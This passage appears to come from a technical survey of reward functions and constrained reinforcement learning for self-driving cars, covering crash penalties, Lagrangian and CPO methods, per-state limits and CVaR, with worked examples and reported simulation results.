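In their worked example, a crash scores −10, staying parked scores −5 and a successful drive scores 10. Staying parked scores 5 more than a crash and 15 less than a success, so a policy with one success for every three crashes does as well on average as staying parked. On a 1 km route, that policy drives half a kilometre before each crash plus a third of a successful drive, or about 0.83 km per crash. Any policy that crashes less often than that beats staying parked. By the 2025 estimate cited earlier, American drivers cover about 800,000 km per police-reported crash, nearly a million times as far. Police reports miss many minor bumps that a simulator would count,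 but not enough to explain the gap.

If the other two returns stayed the same, a crash would need a return of about −12 million for the example to match the human rate. A penalty that large brings back the problem of noise.

The two published rewards that ranked the parked car above the crash did little better than the example. One, for driving through crowds, has an indifference point of 1.02 km per crash. (The appendix prints its crash return as −516, but the formula there gives about −2,342, which matches the 1.02 km.) Even this reward would rank deploying a car above leaving it parked if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. The other reward, for crossing junctions, has an indifference point of five successful crossings per crash, or 0.11 km. A crash in every six attempts is unacceptable anywhere, even though distance is a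 harsh measure for a 20-metre crossing, since junctions are more dangerous than open road.

Low penalties have a practical justification, because an untrained policy crashes so often that a realistic penalty would teach it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, which can now be obtained by training it first by imitation. The designer can also start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

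### What a modest penalty produced at a junction

Cao and Yun tested what policies learn from a modest penalty, such as the 5 points deducted for a collision in their left-turn scenario. If the 1-point reward for top speed is given once a second, a car that drives at top speed for six seconds and then crashes scores 1, which is more than the 0 scored by a car that never moves.

They also built a two-lane roundabout, where the car starts 125 metres to the south and has 13 seconds to leave by the second exit and drive another 10 metres. The reward is 0.5 for top speed, 1 for arrival, −1 for a collision and −0.05 for each lane change. They trained DQN, PPO and A2C (another actor-critic method) for 60,000 episodes, repeated the training five times, and tested each method on 10,000 episodes. They then added an attention mechanism to DQN, which compares the ego vehicle's features with those of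 each nearby vehicle and gives more weight to the vehicles that matter for its route.

| Method | Left turn: crashed | Left turn: arrived | Left turn: froze | Roundabout: crashed | Roundabout: arrived | Roundabout: froze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 56.88% | 29.23% | 13.89% | 14.70% | 33.99% | 51.31% |
| A2C | 65.51% | 34.49% | 0% | 7.20% | 46.35% | 46.45% |
| PPO | 64.45% | 35.54% | 0% | 20.47% | 74.42% | 5.11% |
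| DQN with attention | 14.57% | 52.58% | 32.85% | 12.80% | 83.92% | 3.28% |

The three standard methods crashed in well over half of their left turns. The size of the penalty cannot fully explain this, because the collision penalty was five times the speed reward in the left turn and only twice at the roundabout, where crashes were much rarer. The attention network had the same rewards as plain DQN but crashed about a quarter as often in the left turn. Much of the crashing therefore seems to have happened because the network failed to identify the dangerous vehicle.

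Attention reduced left-turn collisions by 42 percentage points, while successful turns rose by 23 points and freezing rose by 19. At the roundabout, collisions fell from 14.70% to 12.80%, which was less than the variation between test batches, but freezing almost disappeared. Cao and Yun suggest that the network moved off more readily because it was tracking the right vehicles.

The freezing figures include some justified waiting, because Cao and Yun counted every episode that ended without a crash or an arrival as freezing. Other cars sometimes collided with each other and blocked the junction. Plain DQN then drove into the wreckage, while the attention network rightly waited until time ran out and was counted as freezing. To finish within the 13-second limit, a car must average about 24 km/h on the left turn and at least 37 km/h on the roundabout, so one that gives way for several seconds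 may also run out of time and be counted as freezing.

The traffic was simple too. Other vehicles predicted their neighbours' positions three seconds ahead and braked according to right of way, and the ego vehicle received positions and speeds directly instead of estimating them from camera images. The results compare learning methods under one set of conditions and are weak evidence of crash rates on real roads.

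### Why a larger penalty is not enough

Standing still is often the best strategy when a reward function penalizes collisions but doesn't reward progress. *DriveMind* (2025) describes baseline policies trained this way, including a PPO policy that settled at almost zero speed. Another baseline was rewarded for smooth driving, but large safety penalties still made it overcautious. Some designers add a bonus for every moment without a collision, as *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes, but a stationary car also receives this bonus.

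The obvious remedy is to penalise waiting. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a large collision penalty with a penalty for unnecessary stops, equal in size to the reward for correct ones. This requires a simulator that can distinguish necessary stops from unnecessary ones. A cruder penalty on all elapsed time can make crashing worthwhile. One reward function that Knox and colleagues examined deducts 0.1 every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, which ends the episode. If a stopped lorry blocks the road, waiting behind it for ten seconds incurs the same penalty as hitting it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) warns of the same problem.

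Large penalties also make training less stable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) tried penalties of 1, 5 and 10 for failing to get through a junction in time. They observed that larger penalties produce larger gradients, which can harm learning, and this limits how large a penalty can be. Although they varied a time penalty, a collision penalty enters the gradient in the same way.

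Other terms in the reward can also outweigh safety. Most of the reward functions in the 2024 review add up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Two of these functions penalise hard braking, which is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Designers can choose weights that prioritise safety, but the right weights vary with the situation, and there is little guidance on how to set them. A flat crash penalty is also the same for a bump at walking pace as for a high-speed collision with a pedestrian. *How to Brake?* (2025) avoids this by making the penalty proportional to the square of the relative speed, so the penalty for a collision at 20 metres per second is four times as large as for one at 10.

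Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which would at least give the weights a basis outside the simulator. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip is worth $20 to the passenger, one death counts as much as 580,000 trips. This penalty is defensible but again large enough to cause trouble in training.

Some recent research still uses small penalties for crashes. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If a parked car scores 0 and the smaller reward terms are ignored, a policy that arrives twice for every five collisions with vehicles scores the same as staying parked. For collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, it would need three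 arrivals for every five. These figures alone don't determine how safely the trained policy drives, because safe reinforcement learning often adds a cost separate from the reward.

### Ranking the objectives

If safety ranks strictly above progress, no amount of progress can make up for a loss of safety. The car chooses the safest action and considers progress only to break ties. But learned estimates almost never tie exactly, so the car may give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance, and end up standing still. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a tolerance.

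The objectives, from highest to lowest priority, are safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. For each objective, the network estimates the range of returns each action might bring. It discards actions that are worse than another by more than the tolerance, then compares the remaining ones on the next objective. At junctions without traffic lights in CARLA, its collision rate in the lightest traffic tested was 17.5%, compared with 24.8% for a similar learner that used a weighted sum. In the densest traffic, its collision rate was 35.3%, compared with 53.8% for the other learner, and it crossed successfully 63.7% of the time, compared with 43.4%.

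A version that used the ranking to choose actions but not to train the network crashed slightly less often, at every traffic density, than the version trained with the ranking. But in the densest traffic, about 4% of its episodes ended without the car arriving, crashing or leaving the road, compared with less than 1% for the version trained with the ranking. Its extra safety may therefore have come partly from waiting. Both versions still crashed in about a third of episodes in the densest traffic, so having the right priorities did not make up for the network's errors in predicting what would happen next.

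Someone also has to choose the ranking. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, starts from an initial order and swaps pairs of rule groups when doing so brings the ranking closer to people's judgements of which drive is better. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) uses a ranking only to set weights and then adds the weighted terms together, so enough progress could still outweigh a loss of safety.

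### Rules, products and simpler rewards

Other recent designs change how the terms combine. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) scores each candidate action against the traffic rules that apply at that moment, averages the scores, and deducts points for departing from what an expert driver did. The reward has no term for arrival or comfort, so the policy has to learn those from the expert. A weakness of averaging is that if four rules apply and count equally, a car that breaks one keeps three quarters of the score, even if that rule was to give way to a pedestrian.

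*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by factors for qualities such as lane position, speed, time to collision and comfort. It scores driving in 3.2-second stretches, and a collision replaces that stretch's reward with −5. Progress made earlier in the same stretch therefore cannot offset a crash, as it could if the rewards and penalties were added together, but the car keeps its rewards from previous stretches.

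In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) simplified the reward and trained on far more data. Their policy earns up to 100 points for completing its route, and it earns less while it is committing a breach such as speeding. A collision ends the episode and also deducts one point. An older, more complex reward gave the car points for correctly standing still at red lights, and the policy trained on it sometimes learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red.

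The two rewards also gave different results with larger training batches, which a learner needs in order to use many simulators at once. When the batch size rose from 256 to 1,024, the driving score under the complex reward fell from 34 to 2, because the car stayed still on many routes and collected points for position and orientation. The score under the simple reward rose from 21 to 38, and reached 64 with 300 million samples. Roach, the earlier system that used the complex reward, scored 22, and a planner with hand-written rules and advance information about the test scenarios scored 73. The simple-reward policy hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did, though it had trained on 30 times as much data.

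CaRL's reward fails the parked-car check, since a crash halfway scores 49 and staying parked scores 0. But the check compares driving with not driving, while a policy already on the road is choosing between careful and risky driving. A crash forfeits the reward for the rest of the route, and a risky manoeuvre gains little because the total cannot exceed 100 and faster driving earns nothing extra apart from the effect of discounting. A small penalty can therefore be enough. The deterrent weakens along the route, though, because a crash at the start loses 101 points and one with a tenth of the route left loses only 11.

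Sisask and colleagues also used modest collision penalties in their self-play training, drawing each driver's penalty at random so that some would drive recklessly. At the highest setting, which they used for testing, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 2 points, as much as the car can earn from all eight waypoints in an episode. A car that crashes after four waypoints therefore scores about −1, which is worse than staying parked, but one complete drive still offsets two such crashes.

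Their policy also sometimes avoided the penalty for running a red light. The simulator marks a red light with a line across the lane entering the junction, and the penalty applies only to a car that crosses the line. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane.

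## Does a limit on expected cost make the learned driver safe?

A crash penalty forces the designer to decide how much progress a crash is worth. A constrained Markov decision process asks for a maximum crash rate instead. It keeps two separate scores: reward, which covers goals such as progress and comfort, and cost, which records harm, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a limit $d$:

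$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

If a collision ends the episode and there is no discounting, $J_c$ is the probability of a crash per episode. A limit of one in a million then rules out the policy that saves two seconds on every left turn but crashes once in 100,000 turns, however valuable the saved time is. The constraint therefore limits the crash rate, which an average reward does not do.

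### The limit is a budget

A learner that solves this problem perfectly has no reason to keep its expected cost below the limit. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if maximising reward alone always breaks the limit, every optimal policy under the constraint has an expected cost of exactly $d$. Suppose the best permitted policy had an expected cost below $d$. Mixing in a little of a policy that maximises reward alone would raise the reward and still keep the cost within the limit, so the first policy could not have been the best. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that at least one policy can meet the limit.

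In the overtaking example, the careful policy never crashes and has an average reward of 0.60. The risky policy crashes once in 1,000 overtakes and averages 0.72 before any crash penalty. If the limit is one crash in 10,000, the best mixture uses the risky policy in one episode out of ten. It averages 0.612 and crashes exactly as often as the limit allows. Replacing a crash-free policy with this mixture for a gain of 0.012 per episode is the correct solution to the problem as stated, so the safety of the learned driver depends on the limit that somebody chose.

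### The Lagrangian method

Most methods turn the constraint back into a penalty, but one whose weight adjusts itself during training. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and the combined objective is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr).$$

Training alternates between two steps. The policy step holds $\lambda$ fixed and improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward. Actor-critic methods usually add a second critic to estimate future cost, then score each action by its reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times its cost advantage.

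The multiplier step measures the average cost $\hat J_c$ of recent episodes and updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\beta\,(\hat J_c-d)\bigr).$$

Suppose the limit is 0.01, the step size $\beta$ is 50 and $\lambda$ is 10. If 3% of the latest episodes end in a crash, $\lambda$ rises to 11. If 0.5% of the next batch end in a crash, $\lambda$ falls to 10.75.

In the overtaking example, the careful and risky policies score the same at $\lambda = 120$, because the risky one earns 0.12 more and crashes 0.001 more often. Below 120, the learner chooses the risky policy because it scores higher, which puts the crash rate at ten times the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Above 120, the careful policy scores higher and $\lambda$ falls. A learner with only these two policies would switch back and forth, meeting the limit only on average over time. Real policies change more gradually,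 but Fan and colleagues note that the coupled updates can still oscillate. The PID-Lagrangian variant reduces the swings by also reacting to the trend in the cost and to how much it has exceeded the limit over time, but it has more settings to tune.

Once training has settled, $\lambda$ is just a crash penalty, with the advantage that nobody had to guess its size. But if the acceptable crash rate is one in a million, $\lambda$ may have to reach the millions, and a penalty that large makes the average very noisy.

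### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrange multiplier rises only after the policy has broken the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO; Achiam et al., 2017) is designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wen, Duan et al., 2020) describes the steps of CPO and adapts the method to driving.

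CPO runs the current policy and estimates four things: the gradient of the reward $g$, the gradient of the cost $b$, the excess cost $c = J_c - d$, and a matrix $H$ that measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's choice of actions. It then looks for the parameter change $x$ that solves

$$\max_x\; g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^\top H x\le\delta.$$

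The condition with $b$ is the cost limit, with the true cost replaced by a straight-line approximation. The condition with $H$ is the trust region, which keeps the new policy close to the old one because the approximation is only accurate there.

For example, suppose a policy has a single parameter, and each unit of $x$ adds 1 to the reward and 2 to the cost. If $H=1$ and $\delta=0.005$, $x$ must lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

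- If the cost is 0.1 below the limit, the largest permitted step is $x=0.05$, half of what the trust region allows.
- If the cost is 0.1 above the limit, CPO takes the step $x=-0.05$, which gives up 0.05 of reward to return to the limit.
- If the cost is 0.5 above the limit, getting back would take $x=-0.25$, which is outside the trust region, so the problem has no solution.

When there is no solution, CPO takes a recovery step. It ignores reward and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers cost:

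$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

In the example this gives $x=-0.1$, and the excess cost falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

Wen and colleagues observed that a batch collected in a dangerous place can have a high cost even when the policy is sound, and that a recovery step would then slow learning. In their parallel version, four cars share one policy and explore separately. The policy trains only on batches for which the update has a solution, and it takes a recovery step only if no batch has one. This speeds up learning, but the policy may learn least from the most dangerous states. The discarded batches still train the critics.

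They tested the method on two small tasks. The first was lane keeping at a constant 50 km/h on a track 3 metres wide, with steering as the only control. PPO left the lane several times during training, while the four parallel cars stayed inside it throughout. All the methods eventually learned to keep the lane, and the parallel version learned about 35% faster than CPO.

In the second task, a central policy set the accelerations of three cars crossing a junction on fixed paths. Each collision added 50 to the cost and the limit was 5, so a policy could collide in roughly one attempt out of ten and still meet the limit, or more often with discounting. CPO and the parallel version brought the cost down to about 5, while PPO's was about 30. Wen and colleagues wrote that a cost closer to the limit was better, since safety and speed conflict in this task. That agrees with Fan and colleagues' theorem,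 but it also means a method could succeed at this task while colliding regularly.

### Results in larger simulations

*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared constrained methods in MetaDrive, a simulator that assembles random road maps. The car had to reach a destination on 20 maps not used in training, with traffic on three lanes and frequent simulated accidents in the way. Each collision or departure from the lane added 1 to the episode's cost, and an episode could contain many of them.

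Their own method has two constraints. The long-term one is the usual limit on expected cost. For the short-term one, a separate network is trained to predict whether the car will stay within safe states for the next five steps. Hand-written rules define those states by speed, time to collision and heading. PPO trains the driving policy, with a separate multiplier for each constraint. The comparison included PPO and the older trust-region method TRPO, each with a Lagrange multiplier, as well as two methods that apply the cost limit in each state.

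| Method | Reached destination | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 71% ± 19 | 15.25 ± 6.11 |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 63% ± 12 | 2.56 ± 0.89 |
| TRPO with Lagrange multiplier | 27% ± 19 | 1.57 ± 1.06 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic (per state) | 68% ± 4 | 3.29 ± 0.50 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization (per state) | 73% ± 5 | 4.29 ± 0.71 |
| Long- and short-term constraints | 91% ± 11 | 1.31 ± 1.02 |

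The multiplier cut PPO's cost by 83%, and the fall in completed journeys was within the variation between test groups. With TRPO, completed journeys fell much further, to only 27%. The method with two constraints had the lowest cost and the most completed journeys, though its cost was not clearly lower than TRPO's. It still averaged more than one collision or lane departure per drive.

The learned driver could also reach its destination without driving safely. In a separate test of 50 drives through junctions, the two-constraint method completed every drive, but its average cost was 0.64 per drive, which amounts to 32 collisions or lane departures in total.

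Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, obtained more erratic results from a Lagrangian method. Their own system checks each action against a safe following distance, and one of the baselines they compared it with was a DQN with a multiplier. On the simulated highway, the ego vehicle was limited to only 36 km/h. In the adversarial versions of each task, nearby cars sometimes forced their way into the ego vehicle's lane. The table gives the share of episodes without a collision.

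| Task | Training: plain DQN | Training: Lagrangian DQN | Test: plain DQN | Test: Lagrangian DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 0% | 89.5% | 8.6% | 96.9% |
| Merging | 0% | 84.6% | 97.3% | 57.1% |
| Exiting | 0% | 18.6% | 62.1% | 40.0% |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 0% | 79.2% | 5.0% | 37.9% |
| Merging, adversarial | 4.7% | 5.7% | 62.0% | 48.7% |
| Exiting, adversarial | 0% | 43.1% | 27.5% | 64.2% |

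The multiplier reduced training collisions in every task, but in three of the six the finished policy crashed more often than the plain DQN. In merging, the two versions differed less in task completion than in collisions. The plain DQN avoided collisions in 97.3% of tests but merged in only 59.3%, close to the Lagrangian version's 57.1%. Neither version ever took the exit ramp in the ordinary exiting task. The Lagrangian DQN was a baseline for a competing method, so better tuning might have improved it. Still, the results show that adding a multiplier can fail to make a driver safer, even in simple traffic.

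### Policies with the same average cost

Imagine one policy that has a 1% risk of crashing in every scene, and another that drives perfectly in 99% of scenes but always crashes in the remaining 1%, perhaps those with a low sun behind a crossing cyclist. Both have an expected cost of 0.01, so both meet the same limit. Conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst outcomes, cannot tell them apart either if it covers all episodes together, because each policy produces one crash in a hundred. Yet the policy with the blind spot is certain to hit that cyclist. (It does have one advantage: engineers who identify the fatal scenes can keep the car away from them.)

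The obvious remedy is to apply the limit in each state $s$ separately:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k\gamma^k c_{t+k}\,\Big|\,s_t=s\Big]\le d\quad\text{for every } s.$$

In the scenes where it always crashes, the policy with the blind spot then has an expected cost 100 times the limit of 0.01. Feasible Actor-Critic learns a multiplier that depends on the state, so the weight on cost can rise in those scenes and stay low elsewhere. Exact Penalty Optimization replaces these multipliers with a single fixed weight.

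In the main MetaDrive test, neither method had a lower cost than PPO with an ordinary multiplier. In separate tests on four difficult road layouts, Exact Penalty Optimization had a lower cost than PPO with a multiplier on three. Its cost was 0.58 on sharp left turns, 0.60 at roundabouts and 0.46 at junctions, against 1.82 for PPO on each. But it completed fewer drives than PPO on all four layouts. Hu and colleagues report that its policy often left its lane to avoid other vehicles, which lowered its success rate. These comparisons come from researchers with a rival method. The comparisons also measured averages, so they don't show whether the per-state limits removed any blind spots.

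Per-state limits can also be impossible to meet. If a car pulls out closer than the ego vehicle's stopping distance, every available action may lead to a crash. The multiplier for that state will then keep rising. In states the car has rarely or never visited, the network extrapolates the multiplier from other states, and this extrapolation is least reliable in the unfamiliar scenes where a blind spot is most likely.

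### Late crashes

The limit also differs from the crash rate because discounting shrinks late costs, just as it shrinks late penalties. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a crash, so a policy can crash at that step in one episode out of 134 and still meet a limit of 0.001.

The loophole is smaller when the algorithm averages predicted cost over every state the car visits, not just the start of the episode, because the crash is barely discounted in the states just before it. In a 200-step episode that ends in a crash, the average predicted cost is about 0.43 with $\gamma=0.99$. But the limit no longer equals a crash rate, and its meaning changes with the length of the drive.

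A designer can instead use a discount factor closer to 1 for cost than for reward, at the price of noisier cost estimates.

### Why the limit cannot simply be zero

Setting the limit to zero to rule out crashes can leave no policy that meets it. If cost is never negative, an expected cost of zero means that a crash must be impossible, but other drivers can cause collisions that no action of the ego vehicle would prevent. In such traffic, the multiplier grows at every step, and the reward has less and less influence on the policy. If a stationary car never crashes in the simulator, a policy can meet the limit by staying parked, but then the car doesn't drive anywhere.

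*Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit on expected cost at zero. Its method, DSAC-H, assigns a cost to short following distances, a lack of free space around the car and closeness to the lane boundary, and adds 100 for a collision and 400 for leaving the permitted area. The boundary cost shrinks with distance but never reaches zero, so no policy can meet the limit. A multiplier that rose whenever cost exceeded the limit would therefore grow forever, but DSAC-H keeps the weight on cost fixed at 1, so in practice it trains with a fixed penalty.

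DSAC-H differs from an ordinary penalty in how it combines reward and cost. It computes a separate gradient for each. When the gradients conflict, a step that improves one goal makes the other worse. DSAC-H then searches near the weighted sum of the two gradients for the direction that most improves whichever goal would gain least.

In 50 simulated scenarios not seen in training, covering 600 km, the policy had no collisions. Throughout training, it also collided less often than the same algorithm without these changes. However, 600 km is less than a thousandth of the distance American drivers cover per police-reported crash. Zhang and colleagues left near-collisions and aggressive drivers to future work, so we can learn little from their result about undesirable situations.

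Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, set the limit just above zero, at 0.01. They used the traffic simulator SMARTS for three tasks, which were overtaking on a highway, turning left at a junction without traffic lights, and joining a road at a T-junction. Colliding, leaving the road or driving in the opposite lane had a cost of 10. Before discounting, the limit therefore allows one such event per 1,000 episodes on average.

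The researchers chose this limit to keep pushing the policy to lower its cost, and did not expect the policy to meet it during training. Even their best method, COX-Q, finished well above it. In 2,000 test drives per task, harmful events happened in 0.7% of drives at the junction, 1.1% at the T-junction and 5.2% when overtaking, which is 7 to 50 times what the limit allows. Overtaking was especially hard because other cars changed lanes instantly, with no turn signal. A related method, ORAC, had about as many harmful events when overtaking, but 887 of its 2,000 drives ran out of time, compared with none for COX-Q. A strict limit can therefore make the car freeze, just as a large penalty can.

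A realistic limit would have to be much lower still. Police-reported crashes in the United States occur once in every two million 400-metre episodes, a rate 2,000 times lower than the limit in the SMARTS tests.

### Crashes during training

A Lagrangian method is only designed to meet the limit by the end of training. At the start, the multiplier is usually small and the cost critic has been trained on few crashes. In the SMARTS tests, COX-Q had between 1,123 and 1,794 collisions and road departures per task during training. CAL had the fewest, between 739 and 1,675. Yan and colleagues' Lagrangian DQN crashed in about 10% of its training episodes in the easiest task and 94% in the hardest.

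CPO is meant to keep each update within the limit, and in lane keeping it held the expected cost below the limit. But its guarantee depends on the estimates of $c$ and $b$ and on a straight-line approximation, all of which can be wrong. Also, because the limit applies to expected cost, the car may still crash in some episodes.

These crashes harm nobody in a simulator, but they mean that a car could not safely keep learning by this method alone after it is sold.

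### Rare crashes and the multiplier

The multiplier step depends on a measured crash rate, and that measurement is poor when crashes are rare. Suppose the limit is one crash in 100,000 episodes, the policy's true rate is $10^{-4}$, ten times the limit, and each batch contains 1,000 episodes. The chance that a batch contains no crash is

$$(1-10^{-4})^{1000}\approx 0.90.$$

In about 90% of batches, then, the measured cost is zero and the multiplier falls, although the policy is crashing ten times too often.

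With a step size $\beta$ of 100,000, $\lambda$ falls by 1 after a batch without a crash and rises by 99 after a batch with one. On average it rises by 9 per batch, as it should, but the standard deviation of the change is about 32, or 3.5 times the average. The average total rise matches the standard deviation of the total only after about 12 batches, or 12,000 episodes. That is close to $1/p$, so the constraint does not remove the need to wait for crashes.

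Once the policy meets the limit, the signal is even weaker, because about 99% of batches contain no crash. After each of these batches, $\lambda$ falls by 1. This shrinks the penalty, and the policy can become riskier until a crash pushes $\lambda$ up again. A smaller $\beta$ smooths these swings but also delays the response to a real increase in risk.

CPO has the same weakness. After a batch without a crash, it estimates that the cost is below the limit, and the sampled costs are all zero, so they provide no gradient for reducing it. Unless the cost critic still reflects earlier crashes, CPO will take the full step towards higher reward. A batch with one crash has a measured cost of 100 times the limit and may trigger a recovery step. The parallel version may not train the policy on such a batch at all, because the other cars provide batches without crashes.

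None of these driving studies tested a limit on crashes this rare. Their policies crashed often enough in training to give the learner a usable signal, so their results cannot show how the methods would perform near human crash rates.

### Graded costs

One response is to include near misses as well as crashes in the cost. If near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes, a policy with a crash rate of $10^{-4}$ has about 100 near misses in a batch of 1,000 episodes. The learner can then measure the near-miss rate to within about 10%, and the multiplier moves in the right direction almost every time.

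Of the ways to deal with rare dangers, this one has the most support from driving experiments. Hu and colleagues' method essentially adds the check on the next five steps to PPO with a multiplier. The check uses time to collision, among other rules. Adding it roughly halved the cost per episode, from 2.56 to 1.31, and raised the success rate from 63% to 91%.

*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted danger instead of fixed rules. Several learned models simulate the next few steps if the car takes a given action. The cost of a Lagrangian policy then includes the predicted collision risk and the uncertainty of the predictions. When the predicted danger is high, a second policy takes over and limits the car to braking hard enough for the nearest threat.

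They trained the system at junctions without traffic lights in SUMO, another traffic simulator, and counted an episode as a success if it ended without a collision. With the emergency policy switched off, removing the predicted danger from the cost lowered the success rate from 97.8% to 96.7% in an easy scene and from 97.3% to 93.6% in a harder one. Each figure is an average over three rounds of 150 episodes, so the differences are about 5 and 17 episodes out of 450. The drop in the harder scene is probably real, but the one in the easy scene could be due to chance.

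In the busiest scene, the full system succeeded in 97.1% of episodes, the highest rate of the 15 methods compared. SafeAuto was next with 96.7%, a difference of two episodes. The full system also had the shortest journey time, and its median time to collision, 1.1 seconds, was the third shortest. Rong and colleagues call this driving style somewhat aggressive. About 3% of the system's episodes still ended in a collision, even though the cost included a direct prediction of collision risk.

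With a graded cost, the designer also has to translate an acceptable crash rate into a limit on near misses. This requires knowing how many near misses occur per crash, and that ratio can change as the policy learns. If training removes mostly harmless near misses, the measured cost falls but the crash rate stays the same. A cost based on time to collision with the car ahead also doesn't account for vehicles approaching from the side.

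### Learning more from each crash

Another option is to reuse data from past crashes. Off-policy methods train repeatedly on the steps in their replay memory, even after the policy has changed. PPO and CPO discard each batch after using it, so a rare crash affects only one round of updates.

In the SMARTS tests, every method trained for the same 512,000 steps. An on-policy Lagrangian method based on PPO had 430 harmful events in 2,000 test drives when overtaking, 214 at the junction and 289 at the T-junction. A basic off-policy Lagrangian method had 196, 53 and 81, and COX-Q had 103, 14 and 21. The methods differ in more than their use of memory, and Li and colleagues trained each only once, but the gaps in harmful events are large and consistent across the tasks.

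Reusing old data tends to make cost estimates too low. The policy favours actions with a low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only by mistake. The critic then uses the same predictions to update its estimates for earlier states, which makes those estimates too low as well. As a result, a policy can appear to meet the limit when its real cost is well above it.

COX-Q has several cost critics that each predict a range of outcomes, and it can drop the lowest of their pooled predictions. Where the predicted cost is above the limit, it also restricts exploration to changes that should lower the cost without losing reward.

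These measures worked less well when costs were sparse. In simulated navigation tasks where a robot must avoid scattered hazards, the critics underestimated cost early in training, and policies broke the limit in both training and tests. Li and colleagues concluded that this bias, more than how the robot explored, was the main obstacle. They suggest replaying the most informative steps more often. Zhang and colleagues already do something similar in DSAC-H, which sorts stored events into collisions, braking, leaving the permitted area and normal driving, and more often replays those where the critic's error was large. This kind of replay can help the car learn more from crashes in its memory, but it can't add crashes the car has never had.

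## Can training give the worst outcomes more weight?

A limit on expected cost treats a hundred scrapes with a cost of 1 each the same as one serious collision with a cost of 100. Suppose policy A scrapes a bollard in one drive out of ten, and policy B has a serious collision in one drive out of 1,000. Both have an expected cost of 0.1 per drive. The average cost over the worst 1% of drives is 1 for policy A, because every one of those drives includes a scrape. For policy B it is 10, because one in ten of those drives has a serious collision and the rest have no cost.

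This average over the worst fraction of outcomes is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and a learner that minimises it prefers policy A. For returns, where low values are bad, the definition is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(Z)=\frac{1}{q}\int_0^q F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Here $Z$ is the return, $q$ is the tail fraction (1% in the example), and $F_Z^{-1}(\tau)$ is the $\tau$-quantile, the value that the return falls below with probability $\tau$. With $q=1$, the formula gives the ordinary expected return.

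### Learning the spread of returns

An ordinary critic estimates one number for each state and action, the expected return. A distributional critic estimates many quantiles of the return instead. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, used one to drive through junctions with a blocked view. In its simplest form, the update for one quantile after each step is

$$Z_\tau(s,a)\leftarrow Z_\tau(s,a)+\eta\,\bigl(\tau-\mathbf{1}[\,r+\gamma Z_{\tau'}(s',a')<Z_\tau(s,a)\,]\bigr).$$

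The target is the reward plus a randomly chosen quantile for the best next action, and $\eta$ is the step size. The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the target is below the current estimate and 0 otherwise. For the 5% quantile, the estimate rises by $0.05\eta$ when the target is higher and falls by $0.95\eta$ when it is lower. These movements balance when 5% of the targets are below the estimate, which is the definition of the 5% quantile.

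The program computes the CVaR by averaging the lowest quantiles. Suppose that going at a blocked junction returns 10 in 95% of cases and −50 in the other 5%, while waiting always returns 6. Going has the higher mean, 7 against 6. But with a tail fraction of 25%, the CVaR of going is $(0.05\times(-50)+0.20\times 10)/0.25=-2$, while that of waiting is still 6, so a risk-averse policy waits.

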